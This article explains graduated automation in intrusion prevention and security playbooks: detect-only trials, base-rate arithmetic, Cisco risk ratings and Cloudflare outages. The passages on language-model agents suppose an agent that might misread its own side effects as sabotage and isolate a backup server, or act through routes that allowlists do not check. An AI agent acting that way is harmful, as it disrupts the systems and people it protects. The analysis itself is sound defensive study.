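# Graduated automation in intrusion prevention and security orchestration playbooks

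## From intrusion alerts to automatic blocking

Intrusion detection means monitoring computers and networks for signs of break-ins, attempted break-ins, or misuse of existing access. Intrusion prevention software also tries to stop the activity it detects. Since the 1990s, organizations have gradually automated more of this response. At first the software only raised alerts. Later it cut connections, isolated machines, and disabled accounts without waiting for human approval. Defenders also added safeguards over time, such as trial periods without blocking, lists of machines exempt from automated action, requirements for a person to sign off, and ways to undo mistakes.

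Those conditions developed around software that could take only a few kinds of action. A language-model agent, an AI system that chooses its own steps and carries them out through software tools, can take far more, and it is not obvious which of the conditions would still restrain it.

### The tools and the people who run them

*Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)* (Scarfone and Mell, 2007), written for the US standards agency NIST, defines an intrusion detection system (IDS) as software that automates monitoring for signs of intrusion. An intrusion prevention system (IPS) has all the capabilities of an IDS and can also try to stop what it detects. In practice the two differ little, since administrators can usually turn off the prevention features of an IPS and run it as an IDS.

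Either kind of system can use rules to detect attacks. A rule, which vendors often call a signature, is a pattern or condition that triggers an alert or an action. One rule for Snort, a widely used free detection tool, fires whenever a request to one of the organization's web servers contains the text "/wwwboard/passwd.txt", the location of a password file in an old discussion-forum program. Such rules are fast and fairly accurate on known attacks but unreliable on anything else. Scarfone and Mell give the example of a rule that looks for an attachment named "freepics.exe" and misses the same malware under the name "freepics2.exe". The main alternative is to build a statistical profile of normal activity and flag departures from it. This method can catch new attacks, but it also flags many harmless events, such as a large monthly file transfer by maintenance staff that didn't occur while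 the software was building its profile.

The alerts go to a security operations center (SOC), the team that monitors an organization's systems and responds to attacks. A SOC works with many products, including mail filters, firewalls, the directory that holds user accounts, and monitoring software on laptops and servers. Security orchestration, automation and response (SOAR) software runs response steps across all of these from one place. It follows playbooks, which are sequences of checks, decisions and actions, each written in advance for one kind of alert. For example, when the monitoring software reports a malicious file, a simple playbook might look up the file's fingerprint in a database of known malware and check whether the affected machine is a laptop or a server. It would then disconnect a laptop from the network or ask an analyst about a server, and open a case either way.

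### From a copy of the traffic to the traffic itself

Intrusion detection was about twenty years old when Axelsson examined its limits in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). Bace and Mell explain in *Intrusion Detection Systems* (2001) that the earliest systems ran on the mainframes they protected because a separate computer cost too much. An intruder who took over the mainframe could also disable the detector. Cheaper workstations let designers move detection onto its own machine, and commercial products that watched whole networks appeared in the mid-1990s.

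Most of these network products were passive. A passive sensor reads a copy of the traffic, taken from a special port on a network switch or from a tap on the cable, while the original continues to its destination. Bace and Mell's guide already distinguished active responses, in which the software intervenes, from passive ones, in which it reports to people and leaves them to act. But a sensor that receives only a copy has limited ways to intervene. It can send forged "reset" messages to both ends of a connection, each appearing to come from the other end, so that both close it. As Scarfone and Mell note, the resets often arrive after the attack has finished, and they work only for TCP, the internet protocol that sets up a connection before it carries data. A passive sensor can also instruct a firewall to block further traffic from the attacker's address, but this doesn't stop packets that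 have already gone through.

The Slammer worm of 2003 showed how much that delay could matter. The attack fit in a single 404-byte packet, sent over UDP, a protocol that needs no connection, and exploited a flaw in Microsoft's database server. Syngress' *Active Response* (2004), a chapter from a handbook on Snort, uses Slammer as the clearest case for placing the defense inline, where traffic must pass through the device to reach its destination. An inline device can discard a packet or alter it, for instance by changing the path "/bin/sh", which would give the attacker a command prompt, to the nonexistent "/ben/sh".

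Three free Snort add-ons from those years show the stages of the move from alerts to blocking. Snortsam stayed out of the traffic's path and told a firewall which addresses to block, for anything from seconds to years. Fwsnort translated nearly 70 percent of Snort's rules into instructions for the firewall built into Linux. Snort_inline held each packet in a queue until Snort allowed or blocked it. The titles of NIST's guides changed similarly, from detection systems in 2001 to detection and prevention systems in the 2007 replacement. NIST circulated a draft revision in 2012 but never finished it and has since retired it, according to Scarfone and Mell's official catalogue entry. The standard vocabulary therefore still dates from a time when much more network traffic was readable in transit.

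Mistakes do more harm when the device sits in the traffic path. A false alarm from a passive IDS takes up a few minutes of an analyst's time. The same error in an inline IPS can prevent a customer from logging in or stop the monthly file transfer halfway, and the people affected may not know that a security product is responsible. Automated action of this kind against legitimate traffic, a legitimate user or a legitimate machine is a wrongful block. An inline device can also do harm without a false alarm. When overloaded, it drops or delays traffic that people are waiting for, whereas an overloaded passive sensor misses some packets and perhaps an attack. Scarfone and Mell advise buying inline sensors that recognize overload and then either pass some traffic with little or no analysis or discard low-priority traffic. Both responses are risky because an attacker can cause the overload on purpose.

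Around the mid-2010s, start-ups such as Phantom and Demisto began to sell playbook software, and the analyst firm Gartner named the category SOAR. Security automation was no longer limited to handling packets. In response to a single alert, software could remove a message from every mailbox, lock an account and disconnect a laptop from the network.

### Why most blocks can be wrong

Because attacks are rare, a detector that classifies nearly every session correctly can still be wrong nearly every time it blocks one.

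Suppose a network carries 1,000,000 sessions a day, 20 of which are attacks. The detector catches 99 percent of attacks and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of legitimate sessions, and the system blocks every session the detector flags. On average, the system blocks about 20 attacks and 1,000 legitimate sessions a day, so about 2 percent of its blocks are correct.

The general formula is Bayes' theorem. Write *b* for the base rate (the share of sessions that are attacks), *d* for the detection rate and *f* for the false-alarm rate (the share of legitimate sessions that the detector flags). Then:

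share of blocks that are correct = *bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

With *b* at 0.00002, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first unless *f* is tiny. When false alarms far outnumber true ones, as they do here, the share is roughly *b* divided by *f* (van Oorschot, 2019, *Intrusion Detection and Network-Based Attacks*). That gives 0.00002 / 0.001, again 2 percent. The approximation omits the detection rate, and even perfect detection would raise the share only from 1.94 to 1.96 percent, so any large improvement has to come from cutting the false-alarm rate.

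| Legitimate sessions wrongly flagged | Wrongful blocks per day | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | about 1,000 | 2% |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 100 | 17% |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 10 | 66% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 1 | 95% |

The base-rate fallacy is the mistake of ignoring *b* when judging a test by its accuracy, and Axelsson applied it to intrusion detection. He imagined a small installation with a few dozen users that each day writes 1,000,000 log entries and suffers two intrusions, each leaving traces in ten entries. The base rate is the same as in the example above, but he counted log entries rather than sessions. He found that even with perfect detection, the false-alarm rate has to fall to about 1 in 100,000 before two-thirds of the alarms are genuine.

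He then compared that requirement with published tests. Several detectors had false-alarm rates ten to a thousand times too high, at which between one alarm in ten and one in a thousand would be genuine. The best rule-based system in a large evaluation for the US defense research agency DARPA came close to meeting the requirement, but the traffic was simulated, and detection rates in that evaluation fell sharply when the attacks were new to the systems. His base rate was also an assumption, and nobody has since replaced it with a good measurement. Van Oorschot points out that computer security lacks the historical statistics that medicine has for diseases. The 2 percent is therefore an illustration, but the dependence on *f* is arithmetic and holds wherever attacks are a tiny fraction of what the detector examines.

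Axelsson worried that a security officer who keeps seeing false alarms will stop looking at them. Judging by studies of operators in power stations and paper mills, he thought the rate was already too high if half of the alarms were false. Automatic blocking removes the officer, so the errors affect users directly. Whether that is tolerable depends on what the block does. Users may not notice if one session in a thousand is dropped and their program tries again, but a customer who is shut out for a week will notice, even if this happens to only one in a thousand. The average can also mislead, because false alarms are seldom spread evenly. Scarfone and Mell expect many of them to repeat from one sensor to the next, as would happen if a rule matched something that an ordinary business application does all day. A thousand wrongful blocks may then mean that one application has stopped working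 for everyone.

*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* analyzes the problem at the level of users, so the base rate is the proportion of hackers among them. Because acting on every signal is costly and ignoring the signals makes the detector worthless, it proposes policies that specify a waiting time before the response. Another way to improve the odds is to let only some rules block traffic. Slammer's packet was unambiguous, and Syngress picks its demonstration attacks, including the request for the forum's password file, because the rules for them produce relatively few false alarms. The false-alarm rate that matters is that of the particular blocking rule on the particular network, which can be far from the product's average.

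### Blocks that an attacker chooses

The arithmetic so far treats wrongful blocks as accidents. An attacker can also cause them deliberately.

The sender's computer fills in the source address of every internet packet, and the basic protocol does not verify it. Suppose an attacker learns, perhaps by probing, that a company automatically blocks any address from which an attack arrives. The attacker can then send a few packets that match a blocking rule and carry the source address of something the company depends on, such as a supplier or an outside name server that its computers use to look up websites. The company's system blocks that address, which stops the real traffic from it, and the attacker has not had to break into anything. Syngress calls this risk of a self-imposed denial of service one of the main reasons many corporations hesitated to adopt automatic response. It recommends thinking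 twice about any product that lacks an allowlist, which is a list of addresses, accounts, machines or files that automation must not act against.

A better detector does not solve this, because the packets do match an attack and the rule has worked as intended. The error is in inferring from a hostile packet that the owner of its source address is hostile. Scarfone and Mell warn that addresses are often a misleading guide to who is communicating. A false-alarm rate measured on ordinary traffic does not measure how often someone will exploit that inference.

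Two details of the design limit the damage from forged source addresses: what the rule requires before it fires, and how the system responds. A TCP connection opens with an exchange in which the client must acknowledge a number sent by the server. If the source address is false, that number goes to the address's real owner, so a forger who cannot intercept it will not normally complete the exchange. Snort's rule for the forum password file applies only to established connections, which makes it hard to trigger from a forged address. Rules that fire on a single packet, as a rule for Slammer must, lack this protection. For these rules the response matters more, because discarding one forged packet does not affect the real owner, whereas blocking the address stops everything the owner sends until the block expires. Dropping packets is therefore a much better response to Slammer than blocking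 addresses, even though the detection is identical.

### Levels of automation

"Automatic" covers a good deal of ground between a tool that recommends a block and one that imposes it. The usual yardstick comes from research on human factors. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation*, set out a ten-step scale for decisions and actions, here in paraphrase:

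1. The person does everything, with no help from the computer.
2. The computer presents the complete set of options.
3. It narrows the options to a few.
4. It recommends one.
5. It carries out the recommendation if the person approves.
6. It allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts, and always informs the person afterwards.
8. It acts, and informs the person only on request.
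9. It acts, and informs the person only if the computer determines that it should.
10. It decides and acts on everything, disregarding the person.

"A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation" splits a task into four functions: gathering information, analyzing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. Each function can be automated to a different level. A classic IDS automates the gathering and most of the analysis and leaves the other two functions to people. A playbook that pauses for an analyst's approval automates action selection at level 5. An inline IPS that discards a packet and raises an alert works at level 7, or at level 8 if it only logs the event.

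The right level of automation depends partly on how soon a decision is needed. An analyst cannot approve dropping a Slammer packet because the decision must be made while the packet is in transit, so prevention at that point in the network requires level 7 or above. Disabling an employee's account can often wait five minutes for a person to decide. A single organization will therefore run different actions at different levels. IPS products support this, and Scarfone and Mell describe how administrators can usually turn prevention on or off for each type of alert and specify which kind of prevention to use.

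The scale describes how a decision is divided between person and machine. It includes little about what the machine can do, although some of its levels rely on unstated assumptions about this. At level 2, for example, the computer presents the complete set of options, which is possible only if a complete set exists.

### Action types, targets and the enumerable set

Every automated response has an action type and a target. The action type is the kind of intervention, such as blocking an address or isolating a machine. The target is the particular address or machine the system applies it to. An action set is enumerable if someone can list all its action types before the system runs.

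When people in this field call an action set small, they can only sensibly mean that it has few types of action, however many targets each type has. "Block an IPv4 address" is one type, and because IPv4 addresses are 32-bit numbers, it has 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possible targets. IPv6 uses 128-bit addresses, which multiplies the number of possible targets by 2⁹⁶, or about 8 × 10²⁸, but adds at most one type. Scarfone and Mell's guide covers everything a network sensor can do to stop an attack under six headings: end a connection, drop traffic, limit its bandwidth, alter its content, reconfigure another security device, or run an administrator-supplied program.

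A list like that lets people work out in advance, for each type of action, what a mistake would break, how to reverse it, and whether the action may run unattended. The answers also apply, though imperfectly, to targets that nobody has thought of yet. Blocking a stranger's address and blocking the company's own name server are the same type of action but have very different consequences, so defenders need limits on targets as well as on types.

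The last two of the six headings show where the definition needs care. "Run a program" is a single entry, but Scarfone and Mell note that the program could trigger any prevention action the administrator wants. If the administrator wrote and tested the program before the alert, its effects could be inspected in advance, and it belongs on the list as another type with a known behavior. If the system may write the program itself once the alert comes in, the entry doesn't specify what the system will do. "Reconfigure another device" is ambiguous in the same way, because it can mean adding one address to a block list or making any change the device will accept, including one that opens the network to everybody. A set is usefully enumerable only if each entry specifies what the system will do, apart from the target and a few settings such as how long a block lasts.

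Ten action types can form 100,000 sequences of five steps, and some of those will do harm that no single step would. A playbook deals with this by fixing both the action types and their sequences in advance. If a language-model agent can use the same ten types in any order, the types can still be listed, but nobody has reviewed most of its possible plans. If the agent also has a command line, it can write and run its own code, so its action types can no longer be listed either.

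Each of the mechanisms that defenders built, from detect-only modes to staged rollout, can be tested by asking whether it still works if nobody can list the action types in advance. For instance, an allowlist can name a server that automation must never isolate, and the software can check that entry whenever it is about to isolate something. But an agent could achieve the same effect by changing a route on a neighboring device, which would never trigger a check attached to the "isolate" command.

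## Detect-only modes

A detect-only mode runs a rule on live traffic and records what the rule would have blocked, but lets the traffic through. Vendors also call it simulation, monitor or log mode. Because attacks are rare, defenders need to know a rule's false-alarm rate on their own network before they let it block traffic, and detect-only mode lets them measure that rate without cutting anyone off. *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS) (Draft)* (Scarfone and Mell, 2012) advises starting with a few sensors, all with prevention disabled, because a new installation usually raises many false alarms until someone tunes it.

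### The customer's trial period

The procedure varies little between products. Trend Micro's *Set up Intrusion Prevention*, a manual for software that runs on the machines it protects, describes the steps. Administrators set the software to Detect and assign only the rules that the machine needs, which a scan can suggest. Each match produces a log entry. According to a Trend Micro support note, an entry marked "Detect Only: Reset" means that the software would have reset the connection in Prevent mode. The administrators check the matches for legitimate traffic and adjust or remove any rule that matched it. Once they are satisfied that no false alarms remain, they switch to Prevent. They can also set the mode for each rule, so one troublesome rule can stay in Detect while the others block.

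Some rules nearly always need adjusting. One of Trend Micro's rules decodes web requests and checks them for illegal characters, but customers often have to change the list of illegal characters because web applications use different ones. Rules against SQL injection, an attack that inserts database commands into an input such as a login form, drop a request when its score reaches a threshold, and administrators may have to change that threshold for particular pages.

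An empty log may mean that the rule is harmless or that the software isn't working. To check that the software works, Trend Micro has administrators switch briefly to Prevent and try to download the EICAR file, a harmless test file that security products treat as malware. If the download fails and the log records why, the software works, and the administrators return to Detect.

The trial may also never have tested the rule on the relevant traffic. Quintero (2026) notes in *Mastering Intrusion Prevention Systems*, a customer training session from the network equipment maker Cisco, that Cisco's firewall stops inspecting an encrypted connection after four packets unless it can decrypt it. A rule that looks for text inside web requests will log nothing on such connections, even if it is badly written. If the company turns on decryption a year later, the rule will start checking text that the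 trial never covered.

Quintero recommends detection mode for initial deployment and baseline testing, and prevention mode only after customers have tested and verified their policy there. The risk of switching to prevention depends partly on how many rules they turn on. Cisco's four standard policies range from about 600 active rules to more than 42,000, and the most popular has about 10,000.

This advice has changed little since the 2000s, when iTnews' *Traffic control* described how most large organizations phased in their first IPS. They ran it on a copy of the traffic, then moved it inline and blocked only a few things, such as known malware and file-sharing. Perry Jarvis, who managed the network of Burbank, California, ran his on copied traffic for about a month before he wrote a set of rules and put the device inline. When he later changed the configuration, the parks department lost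 access to the web application it used to track the city's trees. He reversed the change, found the cause, and fixed it. He had learned about the city's traffic during the month of monitoring, but he could not have tested a configuration he hadn't yet written.

Working from a copy of the traffic, as Burbank did, is the safest kind of trial because a faulty sensor cannot interrupt anything. However, it can produce misleading logs. Check Point's *Moving From Detect to Prevent* warns that the company's passive sensors, when set to Prevent, log "Prevent" entries even though the original traffic has already gone through. Counting those entries as blocks would overstate how much the product stopped.

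### Rules that arrive in detect-only mode

Vendors also run their own trials before customers start theirs. Trend Micro first ships rules for important applications as "Detect Only", monitors them "for some time", and converts them to Prevent in the next rule update if it confirms that they cause no false detections. It does this only for rules that affect server applications. A vendor can draw on many more networks than any one customer has, but it is unlikely to encounter something like Burbank's tree application, so both trials are useful.

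Cloudflare tests firewall rules on a fixed schedule. The company passes traffic for many websites through its own servers and filters it with a web application firewall (WAF), which is an IPS for web requests. According to Cloudflare's *WAF changelog overview*, a new rule normally logs its matches for a week and then switches to its intended action, usually blocking. When Cloudflare revises an existing rule, it runs the revision as a separate beta rule for a week, so the old version can keep blocking while the new one is being tested.

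A week in detect-only mode is not always enough to test a rule. Cloudflare's *Changelog* (2026) shows that the company moved 31 SQL-injection rules from logging to blocking on April 27, 2026, and disabled two of them a week later. Cloudflare's *WAF Release* (2026) shows that the company put a revised rule into effect on August 25 and withdrew the revision on September 15. Neither changelog gives a reason, so the rules may not have blocked legitimate traffic, but in each case Cloudflare reversed its decision on a rule that had completed its trial.

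Both vendors make an exception for emergencies. Trend Micro always ships rules for important, high-risk vulnerabilities ready to block. Cloudflare issued five emergency releases between August 26 and October 14, 2026, and all eight new rules in them blocked from the start. Scarfone and Mell likewise tell administrators to test updates before applying them unless a threat is already doing damage. The exception makes sense because a rule on trial lets through every attack it recognizes. But it also means that the rules vendors write in the greatest hurry get the least testing. As a compromise, Cloudflare released one emergency rule switched off on May 7, 2026, and left each customer to decide whether to use it.

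The opposite danger is leaving a product in detect-only mode after the trial should have ended. Fortinet's *Protection or Simulation mode* explains that the company's software for protecting laptops and servers arrives in simulation mode, so it detects attacks without blocking them until the customer changes the setting. PwC's *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021), an independent review, describes a similar case at Ireland's public health service, the HSE. An employee opened a malicious spreadsheet on March 18, 2021. On March 31 the antivirus software on that computer detected Cobalt Strike and Mimikatz, two tools that ransomware groups commonly use, but it was in monitor mode and did not block them. On May 14 the attacker encrypted systems across the health service, which shut down all its computers and needed more than four months to recover.

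A detect-only mode protects an organization only if someone reads the log and acts on it. At the HSE, the software detected the attacker's tools on March 31, more than six weeks before the damage, but nobody opened an investigation. Blocking the tools that day might not have ended the intrusion, since the attacker already controlled the machine and could have tried something else. At one hospital, antivirus software detected Cobalt Strike in May but failed to quarantine the files.

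### How many clean trials are enough

Suppose a rule has produced no wrongful blocks so far in its trial. How high could its error rate still be?

Let *p* be the probability that any one trial would have ended in a wrongful block, and suppose that the trials are independent. The chance that *n* trials in a row are all clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound on the error rate is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5 percent:

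(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and statisticians call this the rule of three. Lowering the bound to 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 clean trials. If the true error rate were 0.1 percent or higher, a clean run that long would happen at most one time in twenty. A single wrongful block raises the requirement to about 4,700 trials. If the administrators change the rule in response, they should restart the count, because the earlier trials tested a different rule.

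The definition of a trial depends on the action. For a rule that drops traffic, a trial can be one legitimate session passing the rule. For a system that isolates machines, it is more useful to count each proposed isolation after a person has investigated whether it was justified. Sessions accumulate much faster than proposed isolations. The table assumes 1,000,000 legitimate sessions, as in the earlier example, and 10 proposed isolations per day.

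| Upper bound on error rate | Clean trials needed | Time for a traffic rule | Time for isolating machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 26 seconds | 1 month |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 4 minutes | 10 months |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 43 minutes | 8 years |
| 0.0001% | 3,000,000 | 3 days | 820 years |

Rules that block traffic need the lower false-alarm rates in the bottom rows of the table, because a rate of 0.1 percent would still mean 1,000 wrongful blocks a day on that network. Three days without a false alarm are enough to bring the upper bound down to about one a day. For isolating machines, a rate of 0.1 percent would mean one mistake in 1,000 isolations. Many organizations would accept that, but they would have to wait most of a year for the evidence. The actions that do the most harm when they go wrong tend to be rare, so evidence about them builds up slowest.

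Error rates also add up across rules. If each of 10,000 rules wrongly flags at most one in a million legitimate sessions, together they could flag up to 1 percent. Running the whole policy in detect-only mode and counting its total errors is therefore better than approving the rules one at a time.

Few operators are likely to do these calculations, and some products assess whether they are ready to move from detection to prevention. open-appsec's *track learning and move from learn detect to prevent* describes a web firewall that learns from the requests it receives. The firewall recommends waiting if it needs more requests and time, and later indicates that it is ready to prevent attacks of critical severity.

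Each action type needs its own 3,000 trials, because a good record with one type is poor evidence about another. Cloudflare (2025) reports that its engineers had used a killswitch for misbehaving rules several times without trouble. On December 5, 2025, they used it to turn off an internal tool that tested new rules before release and had no effect on customers' traffic. The rule they switched off had the action "execute", which runs another set of rules, and nobody had used the killswitch on a rule of that type before. A bug that had gone unnoticed for years made the company's older servers return errors instead of web pages. The failure lasted about 25 minutes and affected customers who accounted for about 28 percent of the web traffic Cloudflare served.

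### When the trial is a poor sample

The 3/*n* formula assumes that the trials are independent and that conditions after the switch to blocking will resemble those before it. Neither assumption holds well on a real network.

If one business application generates 3,000 sessions, all built the same way, a rule that does not fire on the first will probably not fire on the rest, so the sessions are closer to one trial than to 3,000. A high session count from a handful of applications is weak evidence of how the rule will behave on others.

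Some legitimate events are also too rare to turn up in a short trial. If a harmless file transfer runs once every 30 days and would trigger the rule, a one-week trial has only a 23 percent chance of including it. The millions of ordinary sessions recorded that week don't help, because none of them resembles the transfer. A trial should last at least as long as the longest interval between regular events on the network, which may be a month for payroll or a year for closing the annual accounts.

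A rule can start to fail without being edited if its input changes. The outage of December 5, 2025 began with work on a serious flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. Cloudflare's firewall had inspected at most the first 128 kilobytes of each request, and attacks on React could be larger, so the company tried to raise the limit to one megabyte for all customers. Cloudflare's *Changelog* reports a surge of false positives from existing rules. Those rules had not changed, but they had been tested on shorter inputs. The company restored the old limit and offered the larger one to paying customers on request.

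Attackers pose a deeper problem because their behavior is not a random sample. An attacker gains nothing by forging a supplier's address to get the supplier blocked while the rule only logs, so even three million clean trials are no evidence against such an attack. If an attacker is already inside the network during the trial, administrators may also mistake the attacker's traffic for normal business and tune the rule to ignore it.

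A clean trial is therefore good evidence about ordinary traffic like that seen during the trial. The real error rate after the switch can be far above 3/*n*. Defenders have to repeat the trial when the rule, its input or the network changes.

### The Cloudflare outage of July 2, 2019

A detect-only trial can cause an outage as well as a false sense of security. In 2019, a rule running in detect-only mode took down most of the traffic on one of the largest networks on the internet, even though it blocked nothing.

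*Details of the Cloudflare outage on July 2, 2019* (Graham-Cumming, 2019) gives an unusually full account of a change to Cloudflare's firewall rules. Graham-Cumming was the company's chief technology officer and had written the firewall years earlier. Rule changes were routine, and his colleagues had handled 476 in the previous 60 days. This one improved the detection of cross-site scripting, an attack that plants malicious code in a web page for other visitors' browsers to run. The engineers meant to deploy it in simulate mode, in which the firewall runs the rule on customers' traffic but the rule blocks none of it.

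A colleague approved the change, and at 13:37 UTC the automated tests passed. They checked that the firewall blocked and allowed the right requests, but not how much processor time it used. At 13:42 the system began deploying the rule to Cloudflare's servers in more than 180 cities, which usually took a few seconds. Three minutes later the first alarm went off. Processors that handled web traffic were running at nearly 100 percent worldwide, visitors to Cloudflare's customers saw an error page, and the company had lost about 80 percent of its traffic. At first some of the staff suspected a new kind of attack.

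The cause was a regular expression, a compact notation for patterns in text. The troublesome part amounted to "anything, then anything, then an equals sign, then anything", a pattern that "x=x" fits. The matching software Cloudflare used worked by trial and error, or backtracking. It assigned the whole text to the first "anything", found no equals sign left over, gave back one character, and tried again, working through the ways of dividing the text between the first two "anythings". Matching "x=x" took 23 steps. With twenty x's after the equals sign, the text was about seven times as long and took 555 steps, and a string of twenty x's with no equals sign took 4,067 steps to reject. Web requests are often much longer, and the servers had to apply the rule to an enormous number of them.

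A limit on the processor time a regular expression could use would have helped, but an engineer had mistakenly removed it weeks earlier while trying to reduce the firewall's processor use. Cloudflare also released the rule to its whole network at once, although it released its ordinary software gradually.

By 14:00 the staff had traced the problem to the firewall, and two minutes later someone proposed shutting it off worldwide. They could not log in to their own control panel, because its login system ran on the network that had failed. Some had also lost access because they rarely used the panel. They had to use a bypass that few of them had practiced, and shut the firewall off at 14:07. Traffic was back to normal by 14:09, 27 minutes after the deployment began. Customers went without that firewall until 14:52, while the engineers confirmed the cause.

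Simulate mode had suppressed the rule's action, but the servers still had to evaluate the rule, and doing so brought them down. Surfing Complexity's *Contributors, mitigators & risks*, a blog analysis of the outage, points out that a simulation is more convincing the closer it is to production, but running one in production is itself a change, with the same risks as any other. A trial on copied traffic, like Burbank's, avoids this danger but shows less about how the device will perform inline.

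Cloudflare restored the lost safeguard and inspected all 3,868 of its managed rules for the same flaw. It also planned to add performance checks to its tests and switch to matching software with guaranteed limits on running time. Trend Micro likewise tells administrators to watch processor, memory and network use during a trial, as well as rule matches. It also warns that its network engine can block packets before applying any rules, and offers a "fail open" setting that lets packets through when the engine fails.

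### Responses with more than one step

A detect-only log is easiest to interpret when each rule has one known action. Quintero lists a few rule actions for Cisco's product, such as dropping a packet or rejecting the connection. An administrator who knows which action a rule would have taken can work out the immediate effect.

Even for an ordinary IPS, a detect-only log becomes less reliable after the first action the system would have taken. Suppose a rule would have blocked a connection at its tenth packet. In the trial the connection continues, and later packets may match the rule four more times, so the log contains five entries for what would have been one block. It also omits anything the block would have caused, such as a program retrying every second or a customer giving up.

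The missing consequences matter much more when a response has several steps. Suppose a language-model agent is investigating a stolen account and proposes to disable it. In detect-only mode the account stays active and the attacker keeps using it, so the agent chooses its second step on a network where the first never happened. Had the account been disabled, the attacker might have moved to another one, and a nightly backup that relied on the disabled account might have failed. The agent might then have recognized that it caused the failure, or it might have mistaken the failure for sabotage and isolated the backup server. Operators badly need to know which it would do, but they can't learn this from the detect-only log.

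This is less of a problem for a playbook because its author fixed the later steps in advance. Reviewers can read those steps and consider what each would do, and lookups can run for real during the trial because they are not meant to change anything. An agent picks each step after seeing the result of the last one. Its operators could feed it an invented result, such as a message that the account is now disabled, but they would then be testing it against their own guess about how the network would react. A separate test network would give real results, but it would lack the real users and attackers whose reactions matter most.

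The clean-trial calculation has the same limit. Three thousand justified first proposals of one type bound the error rate only for first proposals of that type, leaving the rest of the response untested. Testing whole sequences to the same standard is infeasible, since 100,000 possible sequences at 3,000 trials each would require 300 million trials. If nobody can list the agent's action types, nobody can tell which types have had their 3,000 trials and which have had none.

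Detect-only mode also needs a way to decide which operations to suppress, which is easy to overlook when there are few actions. If the list of actions is fixed, the software can intercept "block", "isolate" and "disable" and let everything else run, but this filter will miss some of the changes that an agent can make from a command line. Giving the agent a read-only account is safer because that restriction doesn't depend on a list of actions. Even then, a badly written search could slow down a busy production database for everybody, much as Cloudflare's simulated rule slowed down its servers.

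## Confidence scores and blocking thresholds

A detect-only trial ends in a yes-or-no decision about whether a rule may block. Many products offer finer control by giving each detection a score and acting only if the score reaches a threshold. Administrators can then adjust how readily thousands of rules act by changing one number. How well this works depends on what the score measures and how the threshold was chosen.

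### Cisco's risk rating

Cisco's intrusion prevention products of the 2000s gave every alert a risk rating between 0 and 100. Cisco's *How Risk Rating is Calculated in IOS IPS* (2007) describes the three factors that determine it.

| Factor | What it rates | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | The damage the suspect traffic could do | 25 (informational), 50 (low), 75 (medium), 100 (high) |
| Fidelity | The accuracy of the rule | 0 to 100 |
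| Target value | The importance of the machine under attack | 75 (low), 100 (medium), 150 (high), 200 (mission-critical) |

Cisco set the severity and fidelity of each rule, and customers could change them but seldom needed to. Customers set the target value of their own machines, which was 100 unless they changed it. The software combined the three:

risk rating = severity × fidelity × target value / 10,000, with anything above 100 reduced to 100

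In an online question-and-answer session, Cisco (2006) first gave the formula's divisor as 1,000,000. A customer pointed out that the worst possible attack on the most important machine would then score only 2, and Cisco's staff corrected the formula.

Suppose a rule with severity 100 and fidelity 85 fires on a packet addressed to an ordinary machine. The rating is 100 × 85 × 100 / 10,000 = 85. If the customer has marked the machine as high value, the same packet scores 127.5, which the software caps at 100. Version 6 of Cisco's sensor software dropped packets rated 90 or above by default, according to a reply to a customer on the company's support forum (Al, 2007). The sensor would therefore raise an alert but let the packet through to the ordinary machine, and it would drop the packet to the high-value one.

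The default had only recently become so strict. Version 5 dropped only invalid packets by default. Cisco's staff advised customers to start with a threshold of 100 and lower it as their confidence grew. They expected version 6 to drop packets scoring 85 or higher. At that threshold, the sensor would have dropped both packets in the example.

The formula implies a minimum fidelity for blocking, which varies a great deal with the target.

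| Target value | High-severity rule | Medium-severity rule | Low-severity rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | never blocks | never blocks | never blocks |
| Medium | 90 | never blocks | never blocks |
| High | 60 | 80 | never blocks |
| Mission-critical | 45 | 60 | 90 |

Fidelity is a rule writer's judgment of relative accuracy, so a fidelity of 85 doesn't mean that 85 percent of matches are attacks. That share depends on how common attacks are on the network, which Cisco could not know. A rule can have perfect fidelity and detect nothing harmful. In Pearson IT Certification's *Protecting Critical Resources with Target Value Ratings (TVRs)*, the instructor turns on a rule that detects pings, messages that check whether a machine is reachable. At medium severity, the pings are rated 75 and get through, which fits a fidelity of 100, since the rule always identifies pings correctly. When the instructor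 marks the target as mission-critical, the rating rises to 100 and the sensor drops the pings.

A high score can also make a sensor block traffic when the rule was set only to produce alerts. *SSM-IPS 6.03E1 unwanted blocking*, a thread on Cisco's support forum, describes a user who had set two ping rules to alert only. After the user raised their severity to high, the sensor began to block pings. The rating had passed 90, and the default setting added "drop the packet" to whatever action the rule already had. Someone who thinks of severity as a label for sorting alerts would not expect this.

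Cisco advised against setting the threshold below 25 because some of its rules were only components of larger rules. These component rules matched common, harmless traffic and normally scored 15, so a very low threshold could block that traffic.

### Valuable machines

The formula makes blocking easiest on the machines where a wrongful block may do the most harm. If a company marks its online shop as mission-critical, a high-severity rule needs a fidelity of only 45 to block traffic to it, and when such a rule misfires, customers can't pay. The same rule needs a higher fidelity to block traffic to the receptionist's printer, where a misfire would hardly matter.

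But a missed attack also does the most damage on those machines. According to TCC_2's guide on Cisco's forum, target values let a company apply a stricter policy to its valuable resources and a looser one to the rest. Pearson IT Certification gives the example of a port scan, which is not very alarming on a printer but is alarming on a server that takes orders from thousands of customers. Without target values, an administrator would also have to set aggressive actions on thousands of rules one by one, and each action would then apply to the printer too.

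Both sides are right about the harms they mention. Settling the disagreement requires comparing the two harms for a particular action, and the confidence rating doesn't include what the action would disrupt.

### Adding points

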